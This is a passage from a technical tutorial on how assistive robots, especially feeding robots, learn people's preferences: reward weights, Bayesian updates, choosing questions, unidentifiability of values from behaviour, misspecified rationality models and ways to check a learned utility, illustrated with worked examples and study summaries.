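Most research on this problem applies the weighted sum of features to a whole movement $\xi$, such as one trip of the fork from plate to mouth:

$$R(\xi; \theta) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \Phi_i(\xi).$$

Each $\Phi_i$ adds up one feature along the movement. For seconds and hard contacts, person A's weights are −1 and −10, and person B's are −1 and −40. Only the ratio of the weights affects which movement is best. Doubling both makes a noisily rational person choose more consistently, exactly as doubling $\beta$ would, so researchers usually limit the overall size of the weights and set $\beta$ separately. (The next section covers what happens when they set it wrongly.)

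Engineers can write the features by hand or let a network find them. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compress each of 1,000 sample handover movements into four numbers, and used those numbers as features. This saves engineers work, but the numbers may not match anything a person could name, such as height or speed.

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. In an example from *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, someone prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. With one weight for speed and one for silence, the fast, silent robot gets the highest score, so the designer has to add a third feature for the combination.

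A missing feature does more harm because the robot attributes the person's choices to the features it has. Suppose person A picks the slow approach because the motor whines at high speed. A robot that models only time and contacts will infer that A strongly dislikes contacts. It will still choose correctly between these two approaches. But if someone fits a soft utensil that makes contacts harmless, the robot will speed up and the motor will whine again.

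### One choice at the table

The earlier example of this update started from even odds. Suppose the robot instead thinks it is feeding A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the person again picks slow. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of that choice is still 0.18 for A and 0.998 for B, so

$$P(B \mid \text{slow}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.998}{0.3 \times 0.998 + 0.7 \times 0.18} \approx 0.70.$$

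The person's single answer, slow, raised the belief in B from 0.30 to 0.70. Had the person picked fast, the belief in A would have risen from 0.70 to 0.999. Fast would have been stronger evidence because a person who fits B almost never picks it, while a person who fits A sometimes picks slow by mistake.

A real robot considers many possible weights, usually as a large set of samples, and one choice cannot separate them all. The slow approach takes four more seconds and lowers the chance of contact by 0.25, so it is better for anyone who assigns a contact a penalty of more than 4 / 0.25 = 16 points. Choosing it mostly shows that the person's penalty is above 16. To find out whether the penalty is nearer 20 or 40, the robot needs a different question, such as a choice between the slow approach and one that takes 6 seconds and has a 0.13 chance of contact, which moves the dividing line to 2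 / 0.08 = 25 points.

### Sources of evidence

| Source | What it reveals | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Rough weights for many features at once | Skill and effort in moving the robot |
| Physical guidance | How this particular movement should change | Strength, and contact with a moving arm |
| Choice or ranking | Which side of a trade-off the person is on | Little effort per question, but many questions |
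| Spoken or typed feedback | Reasons and exceptions | A few minutes, and a usable voice or keyboard |
| Passive observation | What the person does alone and what they hand over | No effort, but constant recording |

Learning from demonstrations is the oldest approach in this field, but it suits assistive robots poorly. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that robot arms are hard to steer, especially with a joystick that controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has. People also may not want the robot to copy them. The paper cites research in which people wanted their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive. Many people who need a feeding robot cannot demonstrate at all. A caregiver can demonstrate for them, but then the robot learns the caregiver's trade-off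 between speed and comfort.

Physical guidance lets a person teach a robot during the task. In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024), people and a robot arm moved an object together between support points. The method separates the person's intention (which point they are heading for) from their preference (which path they like to take there). During the movement, the robot infers the intention from the person's actions. Afterwards, it uses the object's final position to adjust the reward weights so that they better explain the path. It then recalculates how the person is likely to respond and what it should do itself.

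When a robot feeds someone, the person's intention might be to take a bite or a drink, and their preference is the path to the mouth. People who guide the utensil with their tongue give the robot evidence of what they want. But a spasm also pushes the utensil, so the robot has to distinguish spasms from deliberate guidance before it learns from either.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

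Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparison questions because demonstrations are informative but inaccurate, while comparisons are more accurate but provide at most one bit of information per answer. Learning the weights from comparisons alone therefore takes a long time.

The person first steers the robot through the task. The robot starts with all weight vectors of length 1 or less equally likely, and the demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ change its belief to

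$$b(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

Here $\beta_D$ represents how well the person can demonstrate. For someone struggling with a joystick it should be low, so that a clumsy demonstration shifts the belief only a little. (The formula is a shortcut, since it leaves out a normalising term that depends on $\theta$.)

The robot then generates two new movements for the person to compare. It looks for a pair where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights. On a robot arm this search often gets stuck, and it may return two odd movements, both far from what the person wants. Palan and colleagues therefore keep the demonstration as a third option. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked movement replaces the demonstration in the next question. Each question then contains at least one sensible movement, and ranking three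 movements has six possible outcomes, compared with two for a pair.

In simulation, this method learned the weights more efficiently than comparison questions alone. Fifteen people then used it to train a physical arm to reach for a target, each taking about 30 minutes. They rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted than one that learned only from demonstrations, and preferred to train it this way. The study with people did not include a robot that learned only from comparisons, so the evidence that the method improves on comparisons alone comes from simulated users.

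Two later works, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), develop the method further. The second includes a theorem that it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first and actively chosen comparisons afterwards. Intuitively, the robot can use the demonstrations to design better questions, but asking questions first doesn't improve the person's demonstrations.

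### Picking a question

The usual way to pick a question is by its expected *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy from the previous section, measured here in bits. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is low when the person would be sure of their answer, whatever their values are. If the two options are identical, the robot cannot predict the answer, but the person would also be choosing at random, so the gain is zero.

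With a belief of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, the robot has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Asking the person to choose between the fast and slow approaches would reduce this by an expected 0.50 bits. If the robot instead offered the slow 8-second approach and an even slower one that takes 12 seconds with a 0.02 chance of contact, the expected reduction would be only 0.005 bits, because both A and B would nearly always pick the 8-second approach. Whether half a bit is worth an interruption depends on how the answer would change what the robot does, which the section on choosing actions covers.

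The most informative questions can be discouraging to answer. Dennler and colleagues explain that the robot learns most from options that its current estimate rates equally. Once that estimate is nearly right, these options are mediocre for the person too. The person keeps seeing mediocre movements and thinks the robot isn't learning, even though its estimate is getting more accurate.

An optimiser called CMA-ES draws candidate movements from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards those the person ranks highest. It has the opposite problem, because the options improve but become hard to rank as they grow more alike. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the same curve, groups them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster.

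They compared the three methods on 100 simulated users and then on 14 university students. By ranking three movements at a time, the students taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to make happy, sad and angry gestures.

| Method | Match to true weights, 4 features | Match to true weights, 32 features | "Adapts to me" (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
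| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.37 | 4.48 | 5.13 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.46 | 4.69 | 4.87 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.52 | 5.18 | 5.50 |

(The match is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged over 30 rounds of ranking by simulated users. The last two columns are the students' ratings.)

The students preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, although its advantage over information gain in ease of use was not significant. But the handover task used four features, and with four features pure information gain recovered simulated users' weights best. The designer of a feeding robot with few features may therefore have to choose between a robot that learns faster and one that appears to the user to be learning. Including the robot's current best guess among the options, much as Palan and colleagues keep the last winner, might provide some of both benefits. Dennler and colleagues pooled the ratings for handovers and gestures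 because the sample was small, so the results are not specific to handovers. They also note that these methods have not been tried with people who have motor impairments.

### What the teaching left out

Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this ambiguity by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

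$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \, \theta_i \, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its $\beta_i$ is zero and its weight $\theta_i$ drops out of the formula, so any value of that weight fits the demonstrations equally well. Standard methods would set the weight near zero, and the robot would carry hot coffee past the laptop at any distance.

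The robot looks for such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the feature it named.

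Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm holding a mug. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward function by 2.1% of the range between the worst and best test movements. The other two conditions made it worse, by 1.8% and 1.6%.

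Much of the benefit came from how the robot processed the demonstrations. Without the extra weight on the named feature, demonstrations from the same condition made the reward function 1.7% worse. When the researchers applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did not reduce workload, and participants were split over which method they preferred.

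Giving more demonstrations is also more work for a person who has already struggled to show the feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot ask comparison questions instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them. If a caregiver's demonstrations all took about the same time but varied in how often the fork bumped the mouth, the robot would keep its estimated weight for time and ask about the bumps.

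In simulation, the corrected belief performed 13.0% better than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap in any one setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people answered ten questions for each task, using movements on a screen. Correcting the belief and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward function, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Telling people which feature to focus on also lowered their workload.

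Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 31.7 for guided demonstrations in the earlier study. The two studies had different participants, and overall workload did not differ significantly. But physical demand may determine whether someone with little arm strength can teach the robot at all.

In both studies, the researchers told participants which goals to teach and told the robot which feature was underspecified. The results therefore show how well people can convey assigned goals once the underspecified feature is known, but not whether the robot can identify such a feature in an unfamiliar person's teaching or discover what that person values.

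In simulations with a single neglected feature, the first few questions focused on that feature improved the learned reward, but further ones made it worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance the feature against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much priority to give the feature in focus. Both methods also start from a list of candidate features, so neither would have found the whining motor.

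### Talking and watching

A person could simply mention the whine. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* tested spoken or typed feedback with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched recorded videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences in three ways, in random order.

| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
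| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparing all pairs of settings | 30 min (time limit) | No, about 41 of 153 comparisons |

A language model sorts each comment into categories from occupational therapy, such as muscle weakness, habits or surroundings. It then writes a default setting for the robot, any exceptions and a reason for each. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default and a larger one when it approaches from the person's side. A second step turns these rules into yes-or-no decision trees. In pilot tests, going straight from comments to trees had caused severe logical errors. The software repeats the process ten times, and another language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults.

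Free comments were much less tiring than the comparisons, but the comparison method was a weak baseline because it asked about every pair, whereas an active learner would have asked only the most informative questions. The questionnaire was faster than free comments and not much more tiring. Participants approved of the settings derived from their comments, but the study did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the other methods would have produced. It therefore shows that people with paralysis can teach a robot through free comments, but not whether this method learns their values more accurately. Its output is a set of rules for speed, announcements and distance, so a complaint about noise would have to be translated into one of those settings. The rules also don't specify how many extra seconds a person would accept to avoid a contact.

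Three occupational therapists reviewed the software's reasoning and rated it highly. One of their few criticisms was that it didn't adjust settings from a diagnosis alone, before the user had said anything. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people who need help with meals to imagine eating out with a robot. These participants, by contrast, did not want the robot to learn about their disabilities. They wanted it to learn their needs and preferences, including how small to cut their food, and to recognise their voice among others at the table. One suggested a teaching mode for showing the robot what they like.

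Kashyap and colleagues conclude that a robot should respond to what it can see, such as fatigue, and to what users choose to tell it, without inferring a diagnosis. Their study had only six participants, all in one country and imagining a robot they had never used, so their views can't be taken to represent everyone's. Still, a robot that uses a weighted sum can follow this recommendation fairly easily. To feed B well, it needs to know that a hard contact subtracts 40 points, but not why B's gums are sore.

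The robot in *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) watches which tasks a person does alone and which they hand over. A model that interprets images rates each task on 15 demands, including lifting, bending, reaching overhead and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands are associated with requests for help. When the person makes a vague request, the robot lists possible tasks and scores each by how well it fits the situation and the person's past requests.

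In one test, the robot received the request "help me with the laundry" after watching videos of someone who had previously asked for help with high reaching, bending or heavy lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions was useful and matched the kind of help the person had asked for before. Without the learned preferences, neither suggestion matched in 7 of the 10 reaching trials and 6 of the 10 lifting trials. Generating suggestions took about a minute on average, or a little over 20 seconds at a faster but less reliable setting.

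The researchers have not yet tested the system with outside users. The system learns which tasks to take over, which is only part of what a person values. Someone may carry their own shopping because they enjoy it or because nobody offered to help, and the system's record would be the same in both cases. A robot that has learned that someone never bends down has also nearly inferred an impairment, even if it never names one. Its builder should at least tell the person what the robot records and let them delete that data.

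### Helping without learning a reward

A robot could also help without learning any weights. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that the robot increase the person's *empowerment*, their ability to affect what happens. They estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. They tested the idea in a shared-autonomy task in which people steered a simulated vehicle.

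*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to more complex settings. It measures influence by the mutual information between the person's action now and a later state $s^+$:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

The measure of a person's influence is high when their different actions lead to different futures. If a robot feeding someone brings the fork on a fixed schedule, whether the person opens their mouth or turns away, the measure is 0. If the fork comes only when they open their mouth, and they do so half the time, the measure is 1 bit. The robot maximises the discounted sum of this measure over time, so it may act now to give the person more influence later, for example by moving an obstacle out of their way.

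A network learns to estimate the measure from observed actions and states, without a model of the person's goals. In simulation, the method outperformed earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in *Overcooked*, the cooking game from the previous section.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, more influence guarantees a minimum level of reward for the person. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible reward functions, not to a person with one particular set of goals, and it holds only when the robot looks far enough ahead. It assumes that every state is reachable and that people's goals are spread evenly over all states. At the table, an even spread would make food on the floor as likely a goal as food in the mouth.

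The measure is also the same for A and B, because it includes no penalty for seconds or contacts. If the slow approach gives people more time to turn away, it also gives them more influence, so the robot will use it for both A and B. That suits B, but A loses 1.5 points a bite. Having influence can also be tiring. A robot that waits for a signal before every bite gives the person more control than one that keeps to a rhythm they like, but someone exhausted by the end of a meal may prefer the rhythm.

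## Telling values apart from mistakes and habits

Suppose a feeding robot has offered someone a fast and a slow approach at every meal for a month, and the person has always picked the slow one. The robot can predict the next choice almost perfectly, but it cannot tell why the person picks the slow approach, because at least three explanations fit the record equally well.

| What the person wants | How they choose | Next choice | Best approach for them |
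|---|---|---|---|
| Few hard contacts | Well | Slow | Slow |
| A quick meal | Badly | Slow | Fast |
| Neither matters to them | By habit | Slow | Either |

The second explanation is more plausible than it looks, because the person may wrongly believe that the fast approach hurts, or may say "slow" to avoid seeming impatient. Another month of slow choices would not help tell the three explanations apart, because all three predict them.

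### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and the planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. A pair is compatible with the person's actual policy $\pi$ if

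$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner satisfies this equation. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A robot that knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Better prediction does not help, because the theorem holds even when the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

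Bayes' rule does not help either, because two compatible pairs always predict the same actions, unlike two recipes that share their first steps and later differ. More observations therefore can't favour one pair over the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, points out that this kind of equivalence is harmless in physics, since anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory. A robot acting on someone's behalf needs more than predictions, because the fast approach is right under one explanation and wrong under another.

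Armstrong and Mindermann also put a number on the possible damage, using an earlier result about corrupted rewards. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function for which

$$\text{regret} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{the largest regret any policy could have}.$$

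For example, suppose one approach is worth 1 point to the person and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which. A wrong choice has a regret of 2. A robot that always goes slow risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no other rule guarantees less. Even after a month of perfect predictions, the robot can't improve on that guarantee without an assumption about the planner.

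### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and have very short programs:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$: the person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless. A robot that believed this would think that nothing it did mattered.
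- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The robot would conclude that the person never makes mistakes.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: the person loses a point for doing what $\pi$ does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The robot would try to stop the person from doing whatever they normally do.

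These pairs are short because a program for $\pi$ needs only a few extra lines to produce any of them. No compatible pair can be much shorter, since applying its planner to its reward also produces $\pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than these, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a sensible account is longer is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and it is the weakest part of their argument. Human behaviour comes from a complicated mind, so a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour.

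Favouring simpler explanations would still leave a dangerous alternative, in which the signs of both the reward and the planner are reversed. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more symbols to write. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, an explanation two bits longer starts out a quarter as likely as the original. With only those two candidates, the robot would permanently assign a one-in-five chance to the person wanting the opposite of what they seem to want.

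### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people choose. Every working robot assumes something, and so do people, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a roughly rational choice, which they can't get from observation alone. Noisily rational choice is one such assumption, and it rules out the reversed pair by stipulating that people pick better options more often. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning values, but every learned utility depends on an assumption about the planner.

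Even with the correct planner, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a *shaping* term, a standard result set out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Ignoring discounting, a reward function that adds 5 points when the fork comes near the mouth and subtracts 5 when it moves away leads to the same choices as one without those points. According to earlier work reviewed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), observing the person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Doing so does not remove the ambiguity about the planner.

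The robot could also plan for the worst reward function that still fits the person's behaviour, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. At the table, a person who reliably prefers the slow approach must assign a hard contact a penalty above 16 points. If the robot considers anything up to 200 possible, it plans for 200. The 12-second approach, with its 0.02 chance of contact, then scores −16, and the 8-second one scores −18. The robot therefore takes 12 seconds, and person B, whose real penalty is 40, loses 2.8 points a bite. How well this method works depends on which reward functions the robot considers, and someone still has to choose them.

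### One slow choice, two levels of rationality

The rationality parameter $\beta$ is the part of the planner that engineers most often have to guess. With $\beta = 1$, one slow choice raised the belief in person B from 0.30 to 0.70 in the previous section. With $\beta = 0.2$, person A picks slow with probability 0.426 and B with probability 0.769, so

$$P(B \mid \text{slow}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.769}{0.3 \times 0.769 + 0.7 \times 0.426} \approx 0.44.$$

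The person did the same thing in both cases. The robot needs three slow choices in a row to become 95% sure of B if it assumes $\beta = 1$, and seven if it assumes $\beta = 0.2$.

A wrong $\beta$ can also lead the robot to the wrong values, however much data it collects. Suppose people really choose with $\beta = 0.2$ while the robot assumes 1 and considers every possible contact penalty. B picks slow over fast about 77% of the time, from which the robot infers a penalty of 20.8 points, about half of B's real 40. For A, it infers 14.8 instead of 10. Because the robot assumes people choose more carefully than they do, it treats their inconsistent choices as a sign that they barely prefer one approach to the other. This moves both estimates towards 16, the penalty at which the two approaches are equally good. If the robot can also use the 6-second approach with a 0.13 chance of contact, it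 will choose that for B, who then loses 1.2 points a bite compared with the slow approach.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, notes that simple algorithms often overestimate how rational people are when they collaborate, and replaces the single rationality parameter $\beta$ with one that depends on the situation. For example, a person might choose carefully at the start of a meal but carelessly when tired. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with human feedback on language models, lets rationality depend on the particular answer as well. If it depended only on the situation, the system would discount every answer given in a misleading situation, including those from people who were not misled.

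### How much damage a wrong planner does

Wrong assumptions about people's mistakes harm reward learning more than the mistakes themselves. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that when the robot knew a person's bias, some biases hindered inference and others helped it. These differences were small compared with the harm done by assuming noisy rationality whatever the person's bias. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

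Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human planning, so a robot's builder needs to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to move a joystick. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like, but whose reward weights the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights. However, this person has to deviate from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which a real person is unlikely to do.

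The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error. If $\theta^*$ are the true weights and $\tilde{\theta}$ the inferred ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \leq \frac{2}{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real action probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde{\pi}$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $\kappa$ is larger when actions depend more sharply on the weights. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the error in the values.

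The limit holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a weight increases, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. Someone who dreads contacts might choose the fast approach to get the meal over with, which would break this condition. A fast choice would then fit either a very low penalty or a very high one, and the robot could infer the wrong one.

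Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed human model affect the inferred reward, using grid mazes and *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control, wrong about the physics or still learning. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then shifted the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As the model improved, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate. Small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the inferred reward.

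This supports work on better human models, but only when the reward has a single unknown number. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify the weights uniquely, and they measure error in the weights, not in what happens when a robot acts on them. They warn that relying on the limit when its condition doesn't hold could lead someone to infer a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

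### Learning the mistakes from data

Engineers could also let the robot learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator moving through grid mazes. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to small rewards along the way, and each kind also had a noisy version. They used a neural network as the planner, which took a maze and a reward function and produced a policy.

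The researchers trained the network in two ways. In the first, it learned how the demonstrator planned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known. The network started as a near-perfect planner, and training adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The first method averaged 90% and the second 86%, compared with 80% for a network that assumed noisy rationality and 67% for one that assumed perfect planning.

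The gain came at a price, because the network was an imprecise planner. When a demonstrator really did plan perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98%, about ten points more than the learned planners. Results for this demonstrator also show how far prediction and values can come apart:

| Planner used for inference | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
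| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned, starting near perfect | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The model that predicted actions best inferred almost worthless values, while the one that predicted them worst inferred the best values. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so a model can infer the right goal and still predict the wrong move. But the bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Because nothing constrained the planner to behave sensibly, training found a planner and a reward that were each wrong but jointly fitted the actions.

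All of these demonstrators were programs that used the same planner in every maze, whereas real people may plan differently in different tasks. A feeding robot could still use the method with known rewards. During set-up, the person could name a target and steer the fork to it. Because the goal is known, any miss shows how the person's control goes wrong, and the robot can allow for that when it later interprets movements towards unknown goals.

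### Habits, and people who are still learning

Noisily rational choice treats each decision as a fresh draw, so it has no place for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A noisily rational model that knows the person wants the shortest walk still predicts route B on day five. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability

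$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy is expected to earn. Each action then gives evidence about which policy the person is following, and the model soon predicts route A.

The difference also affects what a robot infers about values. If a robot treats five slow choices in a row as separate decisions with $\beta = 1$, its belief in B rises from 0.30 to 0.9995. But if the person chose one approach at the first bite, with the same probabilities as before, and never reconsidered, the five choices are no more informative than one, and the belief should rise only to 0.70.

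Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted no better than chance. Their model did nearly as well as a network trained on many recordings of human play, although it adapted to each player from less than three minutes of play. A robot cook trained with their model as its partner also worked better in a team than one trained with the noisily rational model, but they tested this only with a simulated human. They gave the models the reward in advance and left inferring it to future work. Their results still count against using noisy rationality to learn values, since a model that cannot predict behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to infer the right reward from that behaviour.

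A biased user can also be impossible to tell from an unbiased one in a different environment. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. Suppose 80% of bites by one approach are comfortable, but the user registers only 90% of those as comfortable and mistakes 20% of the uncomfortable ones for comfortable. The user then experiences $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of bites as comfortable. An unbiased user for whom 76% really are comfortable would behave in exactly the same way, if the same held for every option. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the user's actions can tell the two apart, and in their simulations every classifier scored 50%.

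Biechy and colleagues offer a partial way to detect confirmation bias, which makes people discount disappointing results from an option they already believe in. If the system makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulation, this separated the two types within 16 to 27 rounds. The test can fail to detect a fixed bias like the one in the example. It would also be unacceptable at a meal, and Biechy and colleagues say that designers should never fabricate outcomes and that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive.

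New users may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a system that infers someone's preferences while that person is still discovering them, like a film service with a new subscriber. A person in their first week with a feeding robot may choose a slow speed only because they have never tried a fast one. The robot should give those early choices less weight and allow for them to change.

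### Checking a learned utility

Varying the situation can expose a wrong assumption about the planner. Suppose B's real $\beta$ is 0.2, but the robot assumes it is 1. B picks slow over fast 77% of the time, from which the robot infers a penalty of 20.8. B picks slow over the 6-second approach 56% of the time, from which the robot infers a penalty of 28. B can't have both penalties, so the assumption must be wrong. If the robot estimates $\beta$ and the penalty together from both questions, it recovers the true values, 0.2 and 40. This works only if B answers both questions with equal care, and the robot needs dozens of answers to measure such frequencies.

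The soft utensil from the previous section can also help test why a person chooses slow. If they were avoiding contacts, they should start to accept fast once they know that contacts are harmless. A person who still chooses slow may be following a habit, or may dislike something the robot does not measure, such as the motor's whine.

Asking the person is the quickest way to find out, but answers also depend on a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, so the question is worth asking again on another day with the options reversed. When the robot tells the person to concentrate on one feature, as in the second study by Merker and colleagues, it assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone. If the person is still thinking about speed, the robot will attribute the effect of speed to the feature it named.

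The robot's record should include the options the person actually had. If someone could not reach the stop button, the robot should not treat their failure to press it as accepting the bite. Skalse and Abate point to research showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

Different kinds of evidence tend to mislead in different ways. Joystick movements are clumsy, spoken comments may be polite, and repeated choices may be habits. An engineer can fit the utility to each source separately and compare the results in the same unit, such as how many seconds the person would give up to avoid one contact. If the estimate is 40 seconds from choices and 10 from comments, averaging them to 25 would hide the disagreement, so the engineer should find out which source is misleading.

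Finally, the engineer should check whether the learned utility predicts both what the person does and what they approve of. The person who always picks slow could agree to try a few fast approaches at a low-risk moment and rate each bite afterwards. Someone who wants few contacts should rate the fast approaches lower than slow ones, someone who wants a quick meal should rate them higher, and someone with no preference should rate them about the same. The robot must not learn from these ratings before the check, and it should ask again later, since sore gums may not hurt until after the meal. If the utility predicts choices well but ratings badly, it is another behaviour model, and the robot should use it only for prediction.

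## Choosing the robot's actions from both models

A robot with a behaviour model and a utility model still has to turn them into a movement. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The robot doesn't know how the person will respond or exactly what the person wants, so it averages over both:

$$a^{R*} = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid s, a^R, \theta)\; Q(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

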